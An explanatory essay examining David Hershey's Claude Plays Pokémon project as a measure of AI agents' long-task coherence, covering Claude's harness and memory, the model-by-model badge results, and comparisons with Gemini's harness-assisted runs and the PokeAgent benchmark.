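# David Hershey on Pokémon Progress as a Measure of Claude's Capabilities

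## Why Hershey chose Pokémon and how Claude plays it

Claude Plays Pokémon is a project in which Claude, Anthropic's large language model, plays *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game that Nintendo released for the Game Boy in 1996. David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, has had successive versions of Claude play the game since June 2024. He treats how far each version gets as evidence of how well it works on long tasks. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming the project publicly and continuously on Twitch, a live video site, where viewers can read Claude's reasoning beside the game.

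Hershey's job is to help Anthropic's customers build agents, systems in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and carries on by itself until it finishes a task. By mid-2024 many of those customers were building agents, and he wanted "some playground for myself" where he could learn by building one too, he said in a podcast interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). A colleague had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a small test, and Hershey took up the idea because it was the most enjoyable one he could think of. He first tried some published agent software, including Voyager, a 2023 project that played Minecraft, but decided he would understand more if he wrote his own.

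At first, Hershey spent what he called an "ungodly number of hours" getting Claude to leave the hero's home and find the professor who hands out the first Pokémon, according to *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, an April 2025 Engadget interview. He posted clips to colleagues on an internal channel and repeated the exercise with each major new model. In October 2024 he considered a public stream but dropped the idea because the model at the time would have given viewers perhaps twelve hours of material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was the first version to get far enough to be worth watching.

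### The game

In *Pokémon Red*, the player guides a boy across a map of towns, roads and caves, seen from above and laid out in squares. The boy catches creatures called Pokémon and carries up to six at a time. In each turn of a battle, the player and the opponent both pick a move, and the game calculates the damage. Each creature has one or two types, such as water or electric, and some types do extra damage to others. Creatures that win gain experience and grow stronger. If the whole team faints, the boy wakes up at a Pokémon Center, a kind of clinic, and can try again.

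Eight towns have a gym, and each gym's leader gives a badge to players who win a battle against them. The player needs all eight badges to reach the final battles. Between the gyms are mazes, such as Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon, a cave of several floors linked by ladders. Many places are also blocked until the player gets a particular item or move. The way to the third badge is typical. The player has to visit Bill, who lives outside the second gym's town and gives the player a ticket for a ship. The ship's captain then provides Cut, a move that removes small trees, including the one blocking the third gym. Further on, the move Flash lights up a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, but a man in an unremarkable building gives it only to players who have caught ten species.

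The game doesn't list these errands on the screen. Players work them out from what townspeople say, and missing one conversation can stop all progress. Engadget reported that one of Claude's more promising runs in early 2025 ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. An ordinary human player finishes the game in about 26 hours, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an early critique of the stream.

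### Why a beaten gym leader counts as a measurement

Hershey's case for Pokémon starts with a weakness in the usual tests, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In these tests, the model gets one prompt and gives one response, which is graded as right or wrong. Very few tests measure whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress, because, Hershey says, such work is hard to grade. If a model spends ten hours on research or a program, somebody has to judge how good the work is, and two judges may well disagree.

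Pokémon progress can be scored without a judge because a player either has a gym badge or doesn't. Winning a badge takes a long series of decisions that depend on one another. "You beat a gym leader," Hershey told MLOps Community. "That's a thing that happens after 10 hours". Fixed events, from leaving the first house to winning the eighth badge, serve as milestones, and a run's score is the last milestone it reached. Hershey takes the score to measure coherence, meaning whether a model keeps to its goal and uses what it has learned over hours of play and thousands of prompts.

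Hershey's colleague Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, also argued to The Information in February 2025 that standard benchmarks miss part of a model's quality, as an SAT score misses part of a person's intelligence. She said multiple-choice questions cannot show how a model handles a task with a goal. Hershey called the game a "more visceral" way of seeing improvement. In January 2026, when he was Anthropic's applied AI lead, he also told the Wall Street Journal that it let the company evaluate a model "in a quantitative way". *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are the Newest Test for Advanced AI* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) repeats the remark.

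In the same newspaper interview, which 3DTested also quoted, Hershey said that Pokémon is "a lot less constrained than Pong", one of the older games researchers have used to test their programs. A Pong player moves a paddle up or down and learns within seconds whether the move was good, while a *Pokémon Red* player can wander for hours without any signal that he is going the wrong way. Pokémon also suits a model that needs many seconds for each decision, because nothing happens in a battle until the player chooses. Its short menus keep the number of choices manageable.

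Badges show clearly how far a model got, but a missing badge does not show what went wrong. A model that circles in a cave for two days may be planning badly, or it may be unable to see where the wall ends. Milestones show the order of progress but not how far apart the steps are, since leaving a house takes a few button presses and crossing Mt. Moon can take days. Luck also affects the result. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-written summary of another interview with Hershey, reports that he looks at progress over several runs. He also compares the exercise to an integration test, according to the summary, which is a programmer's check on whether a whole system works together.

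In 2025 Hershey was unsure how long the measure would stay useful. He told Engadget that Claude might lack only a "tiny set of skills" needed to finish the game, and a benchmark stops being interesting once a model can finish it. The worry is fair, because if a small improvement in vision could get a model through five more gyms, the jump in its score would be weak evidence about its coherence.

### No training, no route, fewer instructions

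Pokémon is a useful measure largely because Anthropic did not train Claude to play it. Hershey wants to keep it that way so that he can see how a model handles an environment nobody prepared it for. In *Claude plays Pokemon*, a talk at an Anthropic developer event in May 2025, he said that he had not asked the company's researchers to make the new models better at reading Game Boy screens. Customers had no use for that skill, and a model specially trained in it "wouldn't be a good reflection" of general progress.

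However, Claude learned facts about Pokémon from its training text, including the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them. According to Summify, Hershey doubted that this knowledge always helps, because half-remembered facts can lead Claude to state falsehoods confidently.

He also refused to give Claude a route. Writing one would have been easy, and Claude would probably have beaten the game with it, but the result would only have shown that Claude can follow instructions, which, he told Engadget, "we all knew."

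The third part of the policy concerns the prompt, the text that describes Claude's task. Earlier models kept making the same mistakes, so Hershey added warnings against them, which he called band-aids. His most common change for a new model is to delete these warnings, and he finds that the model plays "way better" without them.

This habit complicates comparisons between models. If Hershey edits the prompt at the same time as he swaps the model, some of the improvement may come from the editing. That effect could be substantial. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running three companies' models on a basic version of Hershey's software, reports that success at *Pokémon Red* depends heavily on the tools around the model. In Hershey's favour, his changes mostly remove help, so he can't be accused of giving the newer models the answers. But he says the deletions raise performance, so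 a strict comparison would have to test each model with both the old prompt and the new one.

### What happens in one step

A model's harness is the software around it, made up of the loop that calls the model, the tools it can use, its memory and the information it receives. Hershey simplified his harness over time, and the version running when the stream launched in early 2025 was fairly plain. He changed it again for later models. One turn of the loop is a step, which early sources call an action or an interaction.

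Each step begins when the harness assembles a prompt. According to Summify, the prompt held about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of standing instructions, plus descriptions of the tools, Claude's own notes, and the recent history of the game with its screenshots. The full prompt could reach about 100,000 tokens. Extensive experiments cost thousands of dollars.

Claude then writes a short passage of reasoning and calls a tool. In one case that Engadget recorded, a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, had interrupted Claude on its way to a particular square, and Claude decided to flee so as to save its team's strength. It had three tools to choose from:

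- The button tool presses A, B, Start, Select or a direction, singly or in a sequence.
- The navigator takes a place on the current screen and walks the character there, provided that he can reach it.
- The knowledge base tool adds to or edits Claude's notes.

After a button press, the harness returns a new screenshot and a few facts read directly from the game's memory, including the character's location. Claude looks at these, and the next step begins. Hershey also published *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a bare version of this loop for other programmers. It takes a screenshot, reads the memory, sends both to Claude, carries out Claude's commands and starts over.

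Several of these arrangements exist because Claude saw the game poorly. Models of the time had trouble with pixel art, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had particular trouble judging where its character stood relative to its destination. It might know that it wanted to enter a door and still press the wrong direction. With the navigator, Claude names a destination and the software walks the character there. Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, a summary of a talk Hershey gave to programmers in 2025, compares the tool to a touchscreen. Coordinates laid over the screenshot let Claude name a square, and the facts from memory correct it when it misreads the picture. Futurism reported Anthropic's admission that Claude often misinterpreted the screenshots.

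Hershey described the navigator as the only real simplification and the facts from memory as "pretty minor". The second judgement can be disputed, because a human player has to work out his position by looking, whereas Claude receives it as text. The hackathon audience discussed whether this amounts to cheating. It clearly would in a test of eyesight, but it is easier to defend in a test of coherence, since a model that constantly mistakes its own position has little chance to show whether it can plan. Even with all these aids, Claude could still spend days in a maze.

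Claude also sees nothing between the presses in a sequence of buttons until the last one is over. In his talk, Hershey gave the example of a model that orders a long run of A presses to get through a conversation, intending to stop when the conversation ends. It cannot stop, and the extra presses start the conversation again. Worse, Claude has pressed its way through the menu for learning a new move and overwritten a move it needed. Hershey added a line to the prompt telling Claude that it cannot see between presses. This is consistent with his policy because the line explains the tool and reveals nothing about the game.

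### Thirty steps at a time

The knowledge base addresses a different limit, the context window, which is the amount of text and images a language model can take into account at once. A long game overflows it many times. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which presented the project to the public, mentions "basic memory" that let Claude keep playing through tens of thousands of interactions. Claude played for 30 steps and then wrote a summary of what it had done. The summary replaced the detailed record, and Claude played another 30 steps.

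Claude relied heavily on this routine from the first days of the stream. About three days in, Hershey read the step counter during his interview with MLOps Community, and it stood at 16,884, or roughly one step every 15 seconds. At 30 steps to a summary, Claude had condensed its history about 560 times and never had more than about eight minutes of past play available in full detail. It knew about anything older only through its own summaries or notes.

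Summaries alone would make a poor memory over such a stretch. Suppose each one had a 99% chance of preserving a given fact, such as the position of a ladder. The chance that the fact survived 560 summaries would be 0.99^560, or about 0.4%. Even at 99.9% per summary, it would be only 57%. Claude could try to carry everything forward, but then, as Hershey pointed out, the summaries grow.

The knowledge base avoids the repeated copying. It stays in the prompt from one summary to the next, and an entry remains until Claude changes it. Claude decides what goes in, for instance that electric attacks work well against water Pokémon, and how to arrange it. Space is short, however. Summify gives the limit as 8,000 tokens, which over 560 cycles comes to 14 tokens each, or about ten words for every eight minutes of play. A second copy of Claude, acting as a critic, helped to keep the notes in order,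 according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*. Hershey said that he was not sure this was the best design. (Later versions of the harness use memory files, which do the same job.)

So a model's progress depends heavily on its judgement about what to keep, which is one reason the game can test coherence. On the third run of the stream, Claude was lost in Mt. Moon and found an ingenious way out by letting its whole team faint, so that the game would carry it back to a Pokémon Center. According to Engadget, Claude then took its arrival outside as proof that it had crossed the cave, and deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon.

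## The February 2025 comparison of Claude Sonnet models

Anthropic published Hershey's results as a chart on 24 February 2025, the day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chart has a line for each version of Sonnet, the middle size in Anthropic's range of models. The horizontal axis shows the number of steps, and the vertical axis lists milestones, such as collecting an item, reaching an area or beating a gym leader. A line rises when the model reaches a new milestone and stays flat while the model is stuck.

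Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a little further and stalled before the first gym. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges, the third after about 35,000 steps.

Anthropic had kept Hershey's earlier results internal. According to Inc.'s *Anthropic’s Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), Penn said Anthropic was moving away from traditional benchmarks towards tests that more people could understand. But it had not announced beforehand that it would judge 3.7 by Pokémon, and might have picked another demonstration if the model had stalled.

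### Where the older models stopped

Accounts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ, partly because Anthropic released two versions under that name, one in June 2024 and an updated one that October. The updated version reached Viridian Forest, the maze before the first gym. VIVE's *Claude 3.7* (2025), a headset maker's blog post that describes the lines on the chart, gives the forest as that version's last milestone, as does Inc., which interviewed Hershey.

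How far the original 3.5 got is less clear. Inc. reports that it caught a Pokémon and left Pallet Town, where the game starts. Hershey told MLOps Community only that it got out of the house and "meandered around", and he mentioned a first Pokémon only when describing the updated version. The game does not let a player leave town without a Pokémon, so the two accounts may disagree about whether the model got that far. The safest conclusion is that it left the house and stalled in Pallet Town or soon afterwards. Tom's Guide's *Pokémon reveals what AI still gets wrong* describes the earlier models as unable to get far beyond the first town, which fits either account.

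The updated 3.5 Sonnet got as far as Viridian Forest, and 3.7 Sonnet reached the gym in Vermilion City, whose leader, Lt. Surge, gives the third badge. Between those two points are Mt. Moon, two other gyms and the errand for the ship's captain.

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimates that Claude's 35,000 steps took about 140 hours, based on the pace of the public stream. Anthropic did not publish the computing cost, but *Research Notes* reports a cost of about $30 for 2,000 steps on Hershey's basic harness and elsewhere estimates $1,500 for 50,000 steps, which is twice the rate. At those rates, repeating the run would cost an outside programmer roughly $500 to $1,000.

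Anthropic also did not say how many runs each line represented or how much the runs varied. If Hershey ran 3.7 ten times and plotted the best attempt, the chart shows what the model could achieve, not how it typically performed. If he ran it once, luck could account for a badge or more, but hardly for the whole distance between the first house and the third gym.

### Fewer hours on a wrong idea

Hershey's explanation is that 3.7 gives up mistaken beliefs sooner. It "spends less time stuck on assumptions," he told Engadget. The model would still act on a guess for hours, but he said older models would have done so forever. He had heard a similar complaint from Anthropic's customers, whose agents would make a false assumption and then struggle to reverse course.

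*Research Notes* supports Hershey to some extent. It compared Claude 3.7 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, using nearly the same software for each. In one attempt o3 walked straight to the staircase in the opening bedroom, which neither of the others ever managed. But it then misplaced the first Pokémon by a couple of squares and searched the wrong strip of floor for hundreds of steps. Another time it reported a Pokémon Center where there was none and stuck to that error for 800 steps, at a cost of about $100. Claude made similar mistakes but was noticeably more likely to stop and reject its earlier statements. This is one programmer's impression from a small number of runs, and it compares Claude with its rivals rather than with Claude 3.5.

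Landymore, in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, quotes Hershey on a scene near the start of the game. The hero's mother sends him to see Professor Oak next door, but Oak is not there, which confused Hershey when he was five. Claude, he said, typically visits the laboratory, finds Oak missing and concludes that it has to "figure something out". *Research Notes*, however, reports that all three models often mistook Oak's assistant for Oak in this scene and spent hundreds of steps trying to advance the story, although they knew from their training where Oak appears.

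### The threshold argument

Hershey told MLOps Community that the old and new models scored similarly on some ordinary benchmarks, but that on Pokémon the difference was "like night and day". He argued that this happens because one weak skill can block a whole task, so a small gain in that skill can make the task possible.

Hershey gave the example of a spreadsheet. A model might understand the figures perfectly well but be unable to fill in the sheet because it often clicks on the wrong cell. If the next model is just accurate enough to hit the right cell, it can do the job, even though it has not "learned physics overnight", as he put it. Somebody who only chats with the two models would hardly notice a difference.

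A small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long job without an error. If a job takes 200 clicks and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, that chance is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per click, it is 82%. Hershey added that a single error can cancel most of the benefit, because the user has to go back over the whole job to find it. An agent therefore becomes much more valuable once people can usually stop checking its work.

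The argument makes sense of the chart, but it also strengthens the worry that a model could earn several more badges by getting slightly better at recognizing doors and ladders. A player also can't lose a badge, so a model that gets past an obstacle by trial and error keeps its progress, and given enough steps, persistence makes up for some bad planning.

Hershey's other example, programming, shows that thresholds differ from task to task. He said coding agents took off in late 2024, especially with the updated 3.5 Sonnet. That model could not get through Viridian Forest, so anyone judging it by its Pokémon score would have badly underestimated how useful it was to programmers.

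### Extended thinking or better training?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. According to Inc., Hershey said the new Pokémon skills were the "direct result" of this feature, and VIVE gave the same explanation. When Anthropic presented the chart, it more cautiously credited extended thinking together with "agent training", meaning training to use tools and respond to the results until a task is complete. In its main release announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Anthropic claimed that extended thinking notably improved performance in maths and science, and it mentioned the Pokémon result separately.

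The chart cannot separate the effect of extended thinking from that of the new training, because 3.7 had both and the older models had neither. Anthropic could easily have tested this by running 3.7 with extended thinking switched off, an option available to users, but it published no such run. Any lead over 3.5 in that run would have come from training and other changes to the model, and any further gain with the mode switched on would have come from extended thinking.

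The comparison could also have varied the amount of thinking. Developers can limit how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinks, and Anthropic plotted the model's maths scores against the number of tokens it used for thinking. Accuracy rose logarithmically, so each doubling of the thinking brought roughly the same gain. A similar plot for Pokémon would have shown whether the model reaches more milestones when it thinks more.

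The behaviour of o3 is a reason to doubt that extended thinking was enough by itself. OpenAI also built o3 to reason at length, yet in *Research Notes* it persisted in its mistakes more than any other model. A model can use long reasoning to defend a false belief as well as to question it. Claude's training may have been the deciding factor, although it may have needed extended thinking to be effective.

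Anthropic published a second comparison that fits Hershey's view of long tasks. On OSWorld, a test in which models operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started only somewhat ahead of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lead grew as both models took more steps. This makes it less likely that the Pokémon result was a quirk of one game. It doesn't help identify the cause, because the models differ in the same two ways in both comparisons.

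Hershey's habit of editing the prompt for each new model also complicates the comparison, because Anthropic did not say whether every model on the chart had the same prompt and tools. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a 2026 account of later runs, acknowledges in a reply to a reader that the harness changed fairly often. It calls Pokémon "not a rigorous benchmark" because runs are too long and expensive, and it leaves open how the earlier models would do with the newer software.

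### What viewers saw

The public stream of Claude 3.7 provided some of the missing information about how much results varied. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that the stream's second run, which followed what was basically a test, ended at 35,000 steps with two badges. The chart shows three badges at that number of steps. TechRadar's *I’m a massive Pokémon fan and now I’m obsessed with AI models* reported that the stream's best result by April 2025 was the third badge. The published score was therefore genuine, but Claude did not reach it reliably.

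In that second run, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, which at the stream's usual pace was more than half of the run. It walked in loops, tried to talk to opponents it had already beaten and searched solid walls for exits. Hershey told The Information that "optimal pathing is not what we’re good at yet". After leaving the cave, Claude missed the conversation with Bill and kept circling and entering the same buildings, sometimes complaining that the game might be broken. One viewer recalled a run that ended with Claude searching the southern wall of Cerulean City for a way through, when its notes were almost entirely false.

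Before the third run, Hershey's team gave Claude a new memory system with separate files for short-term and long-term notes. A regular viewer quoted in the same critique thought the system improved navigation. Claude still deleted its Mt. Moon notes by mistake because it wrongly thought it had finished there.

Engadget presented the deliberate fainting in that run as one of Claude's more novel solutions, but a viewer who commented on the critique thought Claude was stuck. The game uses the name Route 4 for the road on both sides of Mt. Moon. According to the viewer, Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City and concluded that it could get there without entering the cave. Whenever it strayed inside and began to make progress, it let its team faint so that it could return to the entrance and look for a path that does not exist. The viewer's account explains more, since it covers the repeated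 fainting as well as the first escape.

Claude reached Cerulean City after 69 hours around Mt. Moon. Another viewer credited the second copy of Claude, which reviewed the first one's notes and recognised the loop. If so, the escape is weak evidence that 3.7 Sonnet abandons wrong assumptions by itself, because the harness included a critic to point them out.

Claude also struggled with later obstacles. According to GamesRadar's *An AI’s mission to teach itself Pokémon Red*, it spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, found the way out, and then jumped off a ledge back into town to talk to somebody outside the gym. After reading that it should walk "up the gangplank" of the ship, it noted that it had to press up, but the way aboard was down. *Research Notes* also describes a run in which Claude entered Mt. Moon, got lost, and had a Pokémon dig back to the start more than 100 times.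 It attributes the end of that run to Claude's poor eyesight, because progress depended on cutting down a particular tree that Claude could not tell from the ordinary trees around it.

### The comparison with children

Critics of the chart mostly accepted that 3.7 had improved on 3.5 but objected that it still played poorly. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* judged it worse than a six-year-old and compared the 140 hours it took to earn three badges with the 26 hours an ordinary player takes to finish the whole game. Landymore wrote that Claude was stuck in a game "beaten by literal children for generations".

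Several readers of the critique disputed the human figure of 26 hours, which comes from a website where players report their own times and so leaves out everyone who gave up. The critic acknowledged the bias but thought committed players were a fair comparison, since Claude knows a lot about Pokémon and never quits. Claude's playing time also depends partly on how slowly the model thinks, which has little to do with planning.

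One commenter remembered being unable, at eight or nine, to get out of the first room, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also failed. The player has to stand on a mat and press down, which the picture doesn't make obvious. Children get past such obstacles because they can ask a friend or look in a guide. The commenter later conceded that "worse than a nine-year-old" would have been hard to dispute, but suspected that Claude's planning was not so bad and that its sight and memory were limiting its performance.

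That suspicion matters for Hershey's measure because he wants the score to reflect coherence. The tree example supports the suspicion, but the missed conversation with Bill and the deleted notes do not, since neither depended mainly on reading pixels. In those cases, Claude had the relevant information as text or could have got it by talking to characters, but it drew the wrong conclusion or failed to try anything new.

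Hershey answered in Engadget that finishing the game had never been the aim, which is why he had withheld a route. This is a good defence of the chart as a comparison between models, because Claude does not have to play well for the comparison to work. But Anthropic also presented the result as a sign that 3.7's "ability to maintain focus" would help developers build agents for practical work, and for that purpose it does matter how well Claude plays. By Hershey's account of reliability, a customer gains little from an agent that somebody has to check every few hours in case it has returned to a stage it had already finished.

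## The Claude 4 runs: better planning without more badges

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It again used Pokémon to present its new models but, unlike in February, described how Opus 4 played without saying how far it got. According to 9to5Mac, the company said Opus 4 could play by itself for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the previous version.

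Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 4*, focuses on memory. It says Opus 4 was far better than earlier models at keeping memory files, and it shows a page from a "Navigation Guide" that the model wrote during the game. *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models*, a news summary, quotes some of the guide's advice, including "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which walked in loops in Mt. Moon for days, needed a rule like that. But 3.7 also took plenty of notes, and it often had trouble because it didn't reread them or because they were wrong, so a page of sensible notes is weak evidence of better play unless the model also acts on it.

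In one example of planning that Hershey described, Opus 4 identified that it needed a certain power to progress and spent two days building up its team before continuing. He considered this a new level of coherence because the model stayed on task for a long stretch with little feedback. He said models usually lose track as tasks grow from five minutes to thirty.

### Three badges again

The announcement did not include a badge count. Kylie Robison, a reporter for WIRED, asked Hershey about it in person and posted on X that he said Opus 4 had won three badges, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Although the figure comes from one reporter's account of a conversation, it is credible because Hershey had no reason to understate the result and no Claude model on the public stream won a fourth badge until late 2025. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had left the number out because it had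 not improved.

The "45 minutes" for the previous version is harder to take literally. In the first week of the public stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already spent at least a day in Mt. Moon, according to The Information. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* put the run then in progress at about 215,000 actions by April 2025, which is about 37 days at 15 seconds per action. The 24 hours can't be the full length of an Opus 4 run either, if the model spent two days on its team alone.

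The two figures probably refer to how long each model could pursue an aim before losing track of it, which would fit Hershey's remark about thirty-minute tasks. If so, Opus 4 lasted 32 times as long. But someone had to judge when a model had lost track, and Hershey had chosen Pokémon partly to avoid such judgements.

### Months in Celadon City

Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Neither got further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. Two obstacles in Celadon City, the town with the fourth gym, held up successive models for months.

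One was the gym itself, led by Erika. As at the third gym, the player has to spot a small tree and remove it with Cut. The other was the Rocket Hideout, the underground base of a criminal gang. Arrows on its floors send the character sliding across the room, and its lift works only with a key from a gang member. No Claude model up to Sonnet 4.5 got the key.

Hershey made small changes to the harness between runs but did nothing substantial to get Claude past these places, so the plateau is informative about the models. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up*, a viewer's account from early 2026, argues that the stream is the best test of progress in the models themselves because rival projects give much more help.

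Hershey did notice that Opus 4 behaved differently when it was stuck. He told viewers in the stream's chat that it was so much better at keeping track of things that it got "more distressed" when it couldn't solve a problem. It would be aware that it had already spent 100 steps on something, he said, and he had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. Earlier models had often repeated a failed action without appearing to notice. Noticing a loop improves a model's chance of leaving it, but the model still needs an idea of what to try next.

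Outside the game, Anthropic claimed that its models could handle increasingly long tasks. At the May launch, it said that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, had used Opus 4 on a programming job that ran independently for seven hours. In September it said that Sonnet 4.5 had worked for 30 hours with minimal supervision to build an entire application, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*. In Pokémon, the same model could not get through the Rocket Hideout. Hershey discussed Sonnet 4.5 a few days after the announcement with Field (2025), in the podcast interview *The good, the bad, and the future of AI agents*. According to the episode's summary, they covered the 30-hour run, which produced a chat application, and the model's limitations, including spatial awareness.

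### Whether better play counts without a badge

Hershey has good reasons for his reading. A badge count rises only when a model clears every obstacle before the next gym, so a model can improve at most of the game and still get the same score. The Claude 4 models and their successors also took fewer steps than 3.7 to reach the place where they got stuck. This gain can be measured without judging the quality of a plan.

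The obstacles in Celadon City also depended heavily on vision, which had hardly improved. On MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, Anthropic's reported score rose from 75% for 3.7 Sonnet to 76.5% for Opus 4. The score had risen by more than four points between the updated 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Better planning may not earn a badge if the model has to spot a tree to reach it, but it would still help customers whose agents work with text.

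Critics can answer that Hershey and Anthropic chose badges as the measure. In February, the company presented three badges as evidence of better focus. Three months later, when the count had stalled, it instead offered a page of notes and a story about two days of training. A company can find an impressive episode in almost any long run, but a missing badge is hard to explain away. One commentator took the result as support for slower forecasts of AI progress.

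Poor sight also doesn't fully excuse Claude. A coherent player who suspects he has overlooked something can search a room square by square and write down what he has tried. Celadon City isn't large, and Claude had months. Claude's failure to search methodically looks like the weakness Hershey's measure is supposed to detect.

The programming results do not settle the matter, because a programmer gets feedback that a lost Pokémon player doesn't. When a program won't start or a test fails, the agent has something to correct. In the Rocket Hideout, a player can hold a false belief for days.

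The smaller number of steps is better evidence than either the Navigation Guide or the training episode. It suggests that the later models played better, although it can't show whether planning, memory or slightly better vision was responsible. Anthropic could have made this case at the launch by adding a line for Opus 4 to its February chart. The line would have climbed more steeply than 3.7's and ended at the same height.

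### Gemini finishes *Pokémon Blue*

Claude's plateau looked worse because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed *Pokémon Blue* earlier in May 2025. Blue is a companion edition of Red with the same map and story but a slightly different selection of creatures. Less than three months before Gemini finished, in February, The Information had asked whether finishing the game would be a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Penn laughed and said "we'd be a lot closer", and Hershey said it would make him "question some things".

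Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the project, Gemini Plays Pokémon, after seeing Hershey's. Even Google's Logan Kilpatrick, celebrating Gemini's fifth badge in April when the next best model had three, acknowledged a "different agent harness" in a post that TechRadar reproduced. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* describes Zhang's harness at the time of the win. It differed from Hershey's at almost every point where Claude had trouble:

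| | Claude's harness, early 2025 | Gemini's harness, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshot with coordinates and a few facts from the game's memory | Screenshot with more detailed labels and facts from the game's memory |
| Map | Only what Claude writes in its notes | A text map that fills in as Gemini explores |
| Finding a route | A navigator for places on the current screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans difficult routes |
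| Boulder puzzles | No special help | Another copy of Gemini with instructions for these puzzles |
| Condensing the history | Every 30 steps | About every 100 actions |

The map probably mattered most. It accurately recorded where Gemini had been, whereas Claude had to reconstruct this from its own unreliable notes. The map's blank areas also showed Gemini where to look next. After winning, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer suggested that this was because Gemini had already explored the cave, so the map had no blank areas left to guide it towards the exit.

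Hershey wanted to find out whether the model could keep track of things for itself, and the map does part of that for it. Briefly's *Why Google Gemini's Pokemon success isn't all it's cracked up to be* quotes the usual defence of the map, which is that people build mental maps as they play and current models cannot. That is a reasonable argument for a project that aims to finish the game.

Zhang also changed the harness during the first run. On the stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he wrote that his interventions had improved Gemini's general reasoning and that Hershey had made similar refinements before starting his own stream. He admitted giving Gemini one specific hint, to talk to a gang member twice, because of what he described as a bug. The hint was for getting the Rocket Hideout's lift key, which the Claude models failed to obtain for months.

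The first run took 813 hours. Gemini then finished the game again in 406 hours without any intervention from Zhang, though it still depended on the tools he had built.

Gemini won despite lapses in coherence. Google DeepMind observed what it called "Agent Panic" in both runs, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. Gemini's reasoning deteriorated when its team was weak, and for long stretches it stopped asking for routes, though it still could. According to Google's report, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Gemini also began to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its recorded history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. With enough support, it could still win all eight badges, while Opus 4, whose planning Hershey praised, remained at three.

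Some of the difference did come from the models, including two advantages for Gemini that have little to do with planning. It saw pixel art better than Claude, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes part of Gemini's early lead to its having memorised that a tree on the east side of Cerulean City hides the way out.

Zhang later removed much of the help. Around March 2026, a newer Gemini model finished *Pokémon Blue* without the map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the labels showing where it could walk. According to the same account, that harness was comparable to Claude's, though Gemini could still write programs to find routes. The run is much better evidence of Gemini's own ability than the 2025 win, but it can't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have succeeded under the same conditions. Zhang gives the harness much of the credit for the earlier victories.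 In *Continual Harness* (2026), Karten, Zhang and colleagues attribute the completion of *Pokémon Blue* and two other Pokémon games to a person's repeated improvements to the software.

### Several models in one harness

Researchers have to hold the harness fixed and change only the model to find out how much the model contributes. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues built a public test for this purpose, which they describe in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2026). They argue that the Claude, Gemini and GPT projects cannot be used to rank the models, because the projects differ in what the model sees, which tools it has and how it remembers. The projects also count play in different units, so a "step" in one may cover more play than an "action" in another.

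The test covers *Pokémon Emerald*, a later game, up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones on the way. The researchers ran five models in the same harness, which included route-finding, a memory and a separate critic that looked for mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models' runs.

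The times exaggerate any difference in planning, because the game keeps running while the model thinks. Hershey's harness waits for Claude, so a slow but careful model isn't penalized. Still, Claude's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same model and software. Variation that large adds to the doubt about how typical the lines on Anthropic's chart are.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect than changing the model. With no harness, leading models completed practically none of the test. Models that succeeded in the specialised harness struggled in harnesses designed for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They often misjudged how far they had got in the game, much as Claude had when it deleted its notes on Mt. Moon.

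This result complicates Hershey's treatment of coherence as a quality of the model, because the same model can keep to its goal in one harness and lose track of it in another. Comparing successive Claude models, as he does, partly avoids this problem because they used similar, fairly simple software, so it is more informative than comparing them with Gemini's 2025 run. Karten and colleagues' test stops at the first gym, so it doesn't show how the models would have fared in Celadon City. Sonnet 4.5 passed the first gym in both their harness and Hershey's, and its trouble on the stream began two badges later.

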